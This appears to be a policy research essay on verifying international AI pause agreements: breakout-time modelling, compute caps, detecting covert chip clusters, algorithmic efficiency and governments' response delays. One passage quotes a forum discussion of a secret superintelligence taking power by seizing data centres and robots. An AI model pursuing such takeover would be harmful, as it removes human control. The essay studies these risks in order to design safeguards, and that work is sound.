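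Long pauses would be very valuable if governments could sustain them. In the model, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches F = 1. If the other country's project remains dangerous, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%.

### When the countries are closer together

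The follower in Gan's main example is weak. Its own research proceeds as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power, and most of its early progress comes from the leader's methods. A stronger follower would leave much less time.

| Situation when the pause begins | Breakout time at the start | After two years | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, six months behind | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
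| Six months behind, with half the flow of methods from the leader and more research of its own | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, with half the leader's compute and no outside methods | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | never starts |
| Six months behind, with equal compute and no outside methods | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | never starts |
| Equal in every way, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
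| Equal in every way, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | never starts |

If the countries start with equally good models, a violator moves ahead at once. The breakout time then depends on how large a lead the violator needs to do serious harm. The lead is measured here in months of full-speed progress from the start of Gan's scenario.

Plan A would make the United States and China more alike. As Forethought describes the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%, and both would know the same methods. Davidson worries that this would make China more likely to win a race if the deal collapsed. The deal would also be harder to sustain in Gan's model, because from the first day a follower with half the leader's chips can catch up in six months.

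If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would need a breakout time of only 3.45 months, so a leader and a follower with equal computing power could enter into it. But the breakout time would fall below that after about five months, according to Gan's equation for this case.

The stakes can also be unequal. If the leader would gain 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9.

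### Growing and frozen compute compared

Gan does not model a pause in which the number of chips stays fixed, but the equation for a follower that gets no help from the leader can be adapted to cover one. With growing compute, the breakout time is

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

L is how many months the violator is behind, and d is how many months the pause has lasted when the violator starts to cheat. κ is the violator's research capacity as a share of the leader's, and it equals the square root of the violator's share of the computing power. γ is the growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 a month when computing power doubles every six months.

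If nobody adds chips after the pause begins, the same rule for progress gives

T = (1 − e^(−γL)) / (γ × κ)

For a violator six months behind with the leader's computing power, the breakout time is 5.1 months. This is less than six because the leader had fewer chips while building its lead. With a tenth of the computing power, research runs at about 32% of the pace and takes 16 months. With a hundredth, it runs at a tenth of the pace and takes 51 months. The pause date d cancels out, so the breakout time is the same whenever the violator starts.

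The table covers both frozen and growing compute. In the growing case, the violator's chips multiply as fast as everyone else's. The figures for frozen compute, and for smaller shares of growing compute, are calculations from Gan's equation and do not appear in the paper.

| Violator's share of the leader's compute | Growing, cheats at once | Growing, cheats after one year | Growing, cheats after two years | Frozen, cheats at any time |
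|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 5.1 months |
| 10% | 11 months | 6.6 months | 3.6 months | 16 months |
| 1% | 24 months | 16 months | 9.5 months | 51 months |

A compute freeze makes little difference to breakout time on the first day if the violator has as many chips as the leader. After two years, breakout time is about four times as long under the freeze as it would be with continued growth.

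But 5.1 months is less than the 6.89 that Gan's agreement needs. A freeze stops the breakout time from shrinking, but it doesn't lengthen one that is already too short. If a government can seize every data centre in its territory, it may be close to the first row even under a strict freeze. To get more time, the agreement would have to remove chips or make the violator start from a weaker model.

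Gan's equation can convert a difference in computing power into months of lead. With growing compute and no outside methods, an agreement can start if a follower with the same computing power as the leader is at least 11.6 months behind. If the follower has half the computing power, 7.3 months is enough, so halving its chips reduces the required lead by about 4.3 months. With frozen compute and equal chips, the required lead is only about 8.8 months. The LessWrong proposal needs a conversion like this to decide how many extra chips to allow with an older model, although the number would change with the assumptions.

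A compute freeze does much more for Gan's main example. With fixed computing power, the model gives that follower a breakout time of about 15 months throughout the pause. With growing compute, the breakout time falls from 12 months to 5.74 in the first two years. On the same payoffs, a freeze would therefore keep the follower's breakout time above the required 6.89 months, provided that neither side found better methods during the pause.

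The lower rows of the table better describe a covert project. *Introducing Plan A* says inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips. A violator with that share would need about 41 months to make up a six-month gap under a freeze. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is longer because it is for reaching an intelligence explosion, which is much further away than the paused frontier.

The equation may also overestimate how fast small projects can progress. It treats all the work as research, but a final training run would take a hundred times as long with 1% of the chips. A covert project would therefore have to obtain more chips or find a way to do without a large final run.

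### How fast compute would grow

Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, is on the high side. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems had grown 2.7-fold a year. Companies were also adding more of these systems, so their total computing power may have grown faster than that.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the dollar value of OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Each dollar also buys more computation over time, so the number of operations has grown faster. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because each further tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a data centre and using it.

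Slower growth gives an agreement more time. If computing power grew 2.7-fold a year, the breakout time of a violator with equal computing power would fall from 4.8 months to 1.9 over two years, instead of from 4.4 to 1.2. Plan A projects even slower growth, very roughly 60% a year, for most of the late 2030s, when its main pause would happen. At that rate, five years of pause would reduce the breakout time from 5.4 months to 1.8. If computing power instead doubled every six months for five years, the breakout time would fall to less than a week.

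Governments can also choose the growth rate, within limits. Gan treats it as fixed but acknowledges that a pause could change how much companies invest. Companies that could no longer train better models might buy fewer chips, or they might buy more because they would still be competing to serve customers with their existing models.

### How much more chips speed up research

These calculations depend most on the exponent that links computing power to the pace of research. With Gan's exponent of 0.5, ten times as many chips make research about 3.2 times as fast. Davidson cites a fivefold speed-up from the same increase, which implies an exponent of about 0.7.

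Davidson attributes the fivefold estimate to the AI Futures Project, but its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a lower one in an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He guessed that ten times the computing power would make research about three times as fast, and a hundred times would make it ten times as fast, which is almost exactly what Gan assumes.

The table shows how the exponent affects the results. It includes a lower value of 0.3, at which ten times as many chips only double the pace. The last four rows apply the two equations above to a violator six months behind.

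| | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long explosion, with 100 times the chips | 3 months | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Year-long explosion, with 10,000 times the chips | 3 weeks | 4 days | 14 hours |
| Equal compute, after two years of growth | 2.3 months | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| Equal compute, frozen | 5.4 months | 5.1 months | 4.8 months |
| 10% of the compute, frozen | 11 months | 16 months | 24 months |
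| 1% of the compute, frozen | 22 months | 51 months | 119 months |

A high exponent strengthens the case for limiting chips because it makes an overhang more dangerous and slows down a violator who has only a few chips. If the exponent is low, meaning that chips matter little to research, Plan A's growing stock of chips would be less alarming, which would weaken Davidson's objection, but a compute cap would also do less to hold back a covert project.

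The exponent is hard to measure by observing AI companies, because they tend to add chips, hire researchers and get better AI assistants at the same time. For example, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled does not show how much slower it would have been with half the chips. A better test would be to give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare how quickly they improve their models. The leading companies are best placed to do this because they have both the researchers and the chips.

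Even a good measurement might not apply across the whole range of compute. An experiment could compare teams whose compute differed by a factor of ten, but Davidson's 2040 figure requires the same relationship to hold over a factor of 10,000. Returns could fall long before compute had grown that much, as teams spent more of their time waiting for results. At the low end, a project with 1% of the leader's chips might be unable to run some experiments at all, which would make it slower than any of these exponents implies.

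## Whether a hidden project would be found in time

A project with 1% of the leader's chips could need years to catch up, but that time helps other governments only if they find the project while they can still respond. What they have to look for depends on the kind of agreement.

Under a compute cap, inspectors must find undeclared chips and check that declared ones are not being used for forbidden training. Checking declared chips is easier. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors could do it, because every declared chip would be in a known building where inspectors could cut the power if still in doubt. Methods less drastic than cutting the power would let businesses keep using older models. MIRI describes software by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip.

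Under a capability-triggered halt, inspectors need honest test results and need to know that the developer isn't hiding a stronger model. A hidden model is only a file, and it may be stored on the same legal machines as the model the developer submitted for testing.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists checks that could help find a hidden project, although they were designed for bans on research. Governments could station full-time auditors in AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that their company was obeying the rules. Testers could look for unexplained jumps in a model's abilities, which might point to undeclared research.

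These checks work only if inspectors know which companies to watch. After the trigger, inspectors would also have to find undeclared chips, just as under a cap, and by then there would be many more to count. Governments that wanted a trigger to work would need to start registering chips long beforehand.

### What smuggling shows about chip records

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. More work could probably identify most of these owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. But inspectors also need to know where the chips are. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings, though it searched only for large sites.

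Smuggling gives a better idea of how many chips buyers can hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI started with indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. About half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In another case, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. After adjusting for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a total of about 530,000. A separate calculation from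 the number of dealers in China and their likely sales gave about 700,000. Both figures are very uncertain, but they roughly agree, which is reassuring.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that 25% of all smuggling has been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

This assumption also allows a rough guess at the detection delay, which nobody can measure because no such AI agreement exists. On Epoch AI's timeline, the average smuggled chip had been in China for about a year. If a quarter of cases are discovered each year, the average wait is about three and a half years. The wait would be about seven months if 80% were discovered each year, and more than nine years if 10% were. Inspectors with treaty powers should find cases faster than journalists and prosecutors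 do, but a government with a secret project would be more careful than a chip dealer looking for customers.

### Finding the buildings

A state that keeps chips out of the records must still house, power and cool them. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes. The last column assumes the same training speed per chip as before.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
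|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Difficult to conceal, but possible | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a small building | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Little, since everything fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Clymer's test is only one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

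Electricity records are less distinctive. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power around the clock. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as 100 AI chips.

Satellites are much less useful for finding a hidden project if a small training run can produce a dangerous model. A single site too small for satellites to spot would need most of a year or longer for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but 10,000 chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about three days.

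Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers' reactors produce more than that, so a government might not need the public grid to power such a site.

The computation that chips perform per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If this continues for five years, the same computing power will need only about 12 MW. A violator would have to obtain the new chips to benefit, which would be harder under a cap on production than under a capability-triggered halt.

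### Whistleblowers and inspections

A large hidden project needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them could report it. MIRI regards whistleblower protection as one of the easiest measures to introduce because it requires no new technology. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

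The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another model. Its inspectors can interview staff, and member states can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No government has ever used this power. A similar power in an AI agreement would add little to the chance of finding a hidden project if governments were equally reluctant to use it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, including the one for New START. The IAEA's older safeguards did worse because they concentrated on declared sites, and inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, each weapons programme at those undeclared sites was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

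That record is encouraging if an AI breakout would also take years, but much less so if it would take a few months, because the project could finish before anyone found it. Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace. No known method could reliably find all the small clusters that researchers could use for experiments.

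### How long Plan A's hidden project would take

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that inspectors will trace 98.5% of existing chips. In its example, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That matches the 98.5% figure if China has about a sixth of the world's computing power, or 33 million H100-equivalents, because the untraced 1.5% would be about 500,000.

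The smuggling estimate makes 500,000 look rather low, because smugglers had probably brought more chips than that into China by the end of 2025. Most of those chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use, and many may have worn out by 2029. But American inspectors could not rely on sales records to find the smuggled chips and would need help from the Chinese government.

The authors are also unsure about the number. A reader commenting on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes their estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's relevant computing power if it began a year before the deal, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the 2029 example. Their median at the time was 1.5 million, before allowing for what inspectors might find later.

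In the online discussion of the plan, another reader asked why a covert project would need more than a decade when the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence. A co-author answered that it would have far fewer chips. Without the pause, about half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project would have. If research speed scales with the number of chips to the power of 0.5, the covert project would be about 14 times slower, and a year's work would take it 14 years. With an exponent of 0.7, it would take 41 years.

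This comparison treats the whole industry as a single project. If companies mostly duplicate one another's work, comparing the covert project with one leading company is fairer. The table includes a company with 20 million chips, an illustrative figure.

| Covert project | Compared with | Time to do a year's work, exponent 0.5 | Time to do a year's work, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips | All 100 million research chips | 14 years | 41 years |
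| 500,000 chips | One company with 20 million | 6 years | 13 years |
| 1.5 million chips | All 100 million research chips | 8 years | 19 years |
| 1.5 million chips | One company with 20 million | 4 years | 6 years |

A covert project with 500,000 chips could therefore plausibly take more than a decade, but a larger one might need only four to six years. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. That implies an exponent of about 0.78, which would lengthen these times. Leaked methods or stolen model weights would shorten them, and the authors list how to prevent weight theft as an open question.

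A large project would be hard to keep secret for even four years. If a covert project has a 25% chance of being discovered each year, as in the middle assumption about smuggling, the chance of discovery is 68% over four years and 98% over 14, but only 7% over three months. A state that broke a capability-triggered halt when it was three months from the forbidden capability would therefore probably finish undetected if it could hide the work. These figures exclude the implementation delay. They may also be too high for the longer periods, because a project that stays hidden for its first few years is probably well concealed.

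One of the authors thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 chips. In *AI 2040*, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have better lie detectors. Such detectors are a long way off. The CIA and NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

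### Networks of small clusters

MIRI's draft treaty would let a group of up to 16 H100s go unregistered. That is far too few for a frontier training run, but a violator might link many such groups over the internet. In a 2026 study for MIRI, Rahman used simulations based on published experiments and found that a network of small, unregistered clusters could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware.

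That is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft and equal to the highest threshold in current regulation. MIRI considers the cost unattractive but not prohibitive for someone determined to build frontier AI. To enforce a cap, inspectors therefore have to know how many chips are missing as well as find large data centres.

At 2025 prices, $4 billion would buy about 128,000 H100s. The Supermicro case allegedly involved slightly more computing power, so a diversion on this scale is realistic, although the authorities found out about that one.

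MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) responds by adding a memory limit to the registration rule. Anyone with a group of chips that has more memory than sixteen H100s would have to register it. A violator would then need more sites and more money.

MIRI expects a hidden network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. A single whistleblower could expose it, and an inspection of one site might reveal links to the others. The initial search for existing chips is probably the most important safeguard because the network couldn't exist without enough hidden chips. MIRI also recommends limits on unregistered hardware. It concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret, but nobody has tested these measures against a real attempt.

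According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it is unclear whether widely distributed training can keep up with the frontier. But if it continues to improve, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. This would also weaken a capability-triggered halt, since a state could legally set up the distributed sites before the halt.

### Whether a cap makes hidden chips more valuable

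One argument for Plan A is that a few hidden chips matter less when everyone else has many. In the online discussion of the plan, a participant suggested dismantling the whole chip supply chain instead. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips.

Under Plan A, such a project would have about 0.05% of the world's computing power at the start of 2029 and would give its owner little strategic advantage. But if other countries had given up their chips, it might be the most advanced AI project in the world. Kokotajlo imagined governments still arguing in 2040 about how to restart AI development safely. By then, the covert project would have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research.

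The argument is strongest for people who mainly fear that a rival will gain military or economic dominance. The number of legal chips matters less to those who fear a superintelligence that nobody can control, because a covert project's chips run just as fast however many chips other countries have. Under Plan A, the project could also start with better published methods and perhaps a stolen expert-level model.

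The participant who had proposed dismantling the supply chain replied that AI chips probably last only about five years, so a covert project would struggle to replace them. The participant also gave spies a more than 70% chance of discovering the project, and thought governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would bomb it. A secret superintelligence would probably still need factories and robots to take power, and these would stand out in a world with little advanced computing. Under Plan A, it might be able to take over existing data centres and robots. Another participant doubted that fear of AI would stop governments from cheating, since each could still gain power by going a little beyond the agreed limit.

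Under MIRI's draft, which would keep most chips in inspected data centres, governments that discovered a covert project could respond by restarting their own development. If they had destroyed their chips, they would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or military force.

A member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape inspectors under the draft agreement. After years without frontier research, other governments would have little idea what a project of that size could achieve. To find out, an international body could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as a violator might have. Governments could then estimate the breakout time better, but the body would have to do the research that the agreement forbids, and its results could leak.

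## How better algorithms and skilled staff wear down a compute cap

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so inspectors would have to keep revising their estimate of what a violator's hidden chips could do, even if they knew exactly how many there were. The capability that developers can reach within a fixed FLOP limit also gets closer to the dangerous level every year, even if everyone obeys the limit. This is probably the strongest objection to relying on a compute cap for breakout time.

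Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If it triples in a year, training an equally capable model takes a third as many operations. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, because the two are hard to measure separately.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train when governments cap training at 10²⁴, leaving a thousandfold margin. If training efficiency triples every year, the margin after t years is 1,000 / 3ᵗ. It runs out when t = ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about 6.3 years. After that, a developer could train the dangerous model legally. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the margin lasts three years.

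A violator's breakout time starts shrinking as soon as the agreement begins. The table uses the earlier example of a state with 100,000 H100s, whose final training run would have taken 290 days at that point.

| Years since the agreement began | Final run if efficiency triples each year | Final run if it rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 97 days | 29 days |
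| 2 | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 7 hours |

If other governments needed six months to respond, then after about five months at the slower rate, the final run would be too short for them to stop. At the faster rate, this would happen in less than three months. Experiments and preparation would add some time to these figures.

### How fast the required compute is falling

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated from 231 models that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

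Scher and colleagues point out that at this rate, the minimum size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor must also fall threefold a year. A threshold of sixteen H100s would drop to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

More recent estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the gains from later stages of training. For each level of benchmark performance, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average.

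The full post illustrates the trend with two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months later and did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

The method is sensitive to unusual models, and the yearly rates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across performance levels. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models had driven the result. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Developers may also have trained newer models to do well on these benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gains. The post's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

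Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, reviews published estimates of algorithmic progress and gives an estimate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | How long a thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
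| MIRI, median | Most efficient models at each performance level | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Same | 57-fold | 20 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement from published estimates | 10-fold | 3 years |

Under Ho's interval alone, the same cap could last anywhere from 21 months to ten years, so negotiators could not responsibly plan around the middle of that range.

The highest rates may also be the wrong ones to apply to a cap, because MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a smaller model on the stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

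A violator cannot use distillation to get much beyond the best model it has access to. If a low cap stops everyone well short of the danger level, there is no dangerous model to copy, and a violator should make the last part of its progress at the slower rate seen at the frontier. Under a capability-triggered halt, a model just short of the forbidden capability already exists, so a violator that stole or secretly used it could make most of its progress at the faster rate.

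### Cheaper use is a different measure

The price of using AI has also fallen fast, but that fall is a poor guide to how long a cap will last. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from around 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

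Prices fall for reasons unrelated to training. Companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it, which may be why its price falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Chips also get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

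Even so, running AI systems with less compute matters for breakout time if those systems do the research. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a covert project with a fixed stock of chips could run three times as many AI researchers after one year and nine times as many after two, even under a limit on training compute.

### Whether small projects get the same gains

A small covert project might benefit less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where past gains came from. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference.

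All the changes tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer behind today's language models, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. Earlier work had put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

Much of the difference seems to come from methods that help more in larger training runs. In the experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 training runs gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the study could reconstruct.

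For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold over the period, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold margin would last about 25 years.

This offers limited reassurance, because one H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in under half a minute. The study's estimate for 2023 assumes training runs of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, only slightly more than MIRI's draft would let anyone use without supervision. A covert project with 1,000 H100s could complete a run that size in nine hours, so it would get nearly all the gains in that estimate. It would miss only the methods that need runs much larger than it could manage.

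A cap could also slow the discovery of such methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If that is right, better algorithms would erode a cap's margin more slowly than past trends imply.

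But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found methods that work at large scale because they were searching at that scale, and suggests that research could be redirected. A cap would give everyone, including violators, a strong reason to look for methods that work with few chips.

Epoch AI also objects to extrapolating the experimental results by about five orders of magnitude, since the largest experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. It adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data is probably an easier explanation for this. If a small project can use that data too, its size may not hold it back much.

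### Lowering the cap, restricting research and limiting publication

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, as Miotti proposed and MIRI's draft allows. To keep a thousandfold margin for two years, they would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ if efficiency rose threefold each year, or to 10²² if it rose tenfold each year.

This would stop legal developers from reaching the danger level and from building better models for a violator to start from, but it would not slow a violator's own training run. To keep that run at 290 days, inspectors would have to cut the number of chips a violator could use from 100,000 to about 11,000 after two years at the slower rate, or to 1,000 at the faster one. Smaller stocks of chips are easier to hide, so inspection would become harder as it needed to become more thorough.

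Restricting research would slow the loss of margin. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from tenfold to threefold, a thousandfold margin would last 6.3 years instead of three. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. A jump of that size would shorten a 290-day run to 40 days, and other governments might not know it had happened. Scher and colleagues also worry about completely different kinds of AI that might need far fewer chips.

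A covert project could ignore the restrictions and do its own research, but it would have few chips and few people. It would also lose the methods it would have learned from others, and in Gan's model those methods account for most of a follower's early progress. The restrictions would therefore lengthen breakout time most for the violators that depend most on outside work.

Limiting publication is a weaker version of the same idea. Legal research would continue, but its results would reach a covert project only through spies or leaks. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, a commenter proposed restricting advanced methods to researchers with security clearances, and compared this with American secrecy about radar and nuclear weapons. They noted that Google had freely published the Transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic then built on.

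Another participant objected that the proposal would place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of any very efficient method and each could use it in secret. Secrecy would thus lengthen breakout time for third countries and private groups, but hardly at all for the two governments with the most chips. Kokotajlo also objected that restrictions on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Plan A has the opposite drawback, since publishing everything gives a violator the best methods without the work of developing them.

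Limits on research and publication work best if they start early, before researchers find whatever would make a small stock of chips dangerous.

### What the staff know

A violator also needs people who can make the methods work. Much of their skill comes from practice, and published instructions can be wrong. For example, a widely used rule published in 2020 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data was inaccurate, partly because researchers had derived it from small models. Another team corrected it in 2022.

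Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with an older training method when they used large batches of data, although others had shown that the method can work almost as well as the modern one with the right settings. The field took years to find the best way to scale up Transformers, and a new team with the same papers and chips might have to repeat some of that work.

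A capability-triggered halt lets a state keep all this experience. Until the trigger, its engineers train the largest models in the world, learn what goes wrong and record the settings that work. When the halt begins, the state still has the complete team that built a nearly dangerous model a few weeks earlier. It loses that team only if the laboratories close and the staff find other work.

A low cap would break up the largest projects sooner. The state would keep its papers and code, and many of its experts would still remember a lot. But the experts would no longer work together. After several years, none of them would have recently worked on a legal training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and younger engineers would never have worked on one.

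Iran kept the experience it gained with advanced centrifuges, which supports halting a programme before the state gains such skills. But Iran's engineers had kept working, so the case does not show how quickly skills fade after a programme closes.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI thinks fast software progress helps explain this, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. An experienced team can evidently reproduce a known capability quickly, but this is limited evidence about rebuilding because DeepSeek's team was already assembled and working.

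The time needed to reassemble a team could become the largest part of breakout time. Suppose, for illustration, that reassembly takes six months and the violator has 100,000 chips. When the agreement begins, breakout takes about 15 months, six to reassemble the team and about nine for the final run. Two years later, with efficiency tripling each year, the run takes about one month and breakout about seven. A state that had kept its laboratories open would need only the month for the run.

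Existing AI models could shorten this delay too. A model that can help with AI research remains usable as long as someone has a copy of its weights. A state that dismissed its engineers but kept such a model could start work with fewer engineers and use the model to help train replacements.

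## Whether governments would act within the time left

Once governments discover a violation, they have to confirm it, decide how to respond and then act. The implementation delay includes all three steps. In nuclear arms control, confirming and deciding have usually taken much longer than acting.

Iran's nuclear program is a well-documented example. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In November 2003, the head of the IAEA reported that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations for years. The agency's board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. It took 15 months to confirm the facts and another 37 to agree on sanctions.

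| Case | Evidence or open breach | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | US spy plane photographs the sites, 14 October 1962 | After a blockade and a secret bargain, Moscow agrees to remove them, 28 October | 2 weeks |
| Syria's hidden reactor | Israel obtains photographs from inside, March 2007 | Israeli air strike, September 2007 | 6 months |
| North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Announcement, January 2003 | UN sanctions after its first nuclear test, October 2006 | 3 years 9 months |
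| Iran's secret enrichment plant | Public exposure, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| Russia's banned cruise missile | US public accusation, July 2014 | US leaves the treaty, August 2019 | 5 years |

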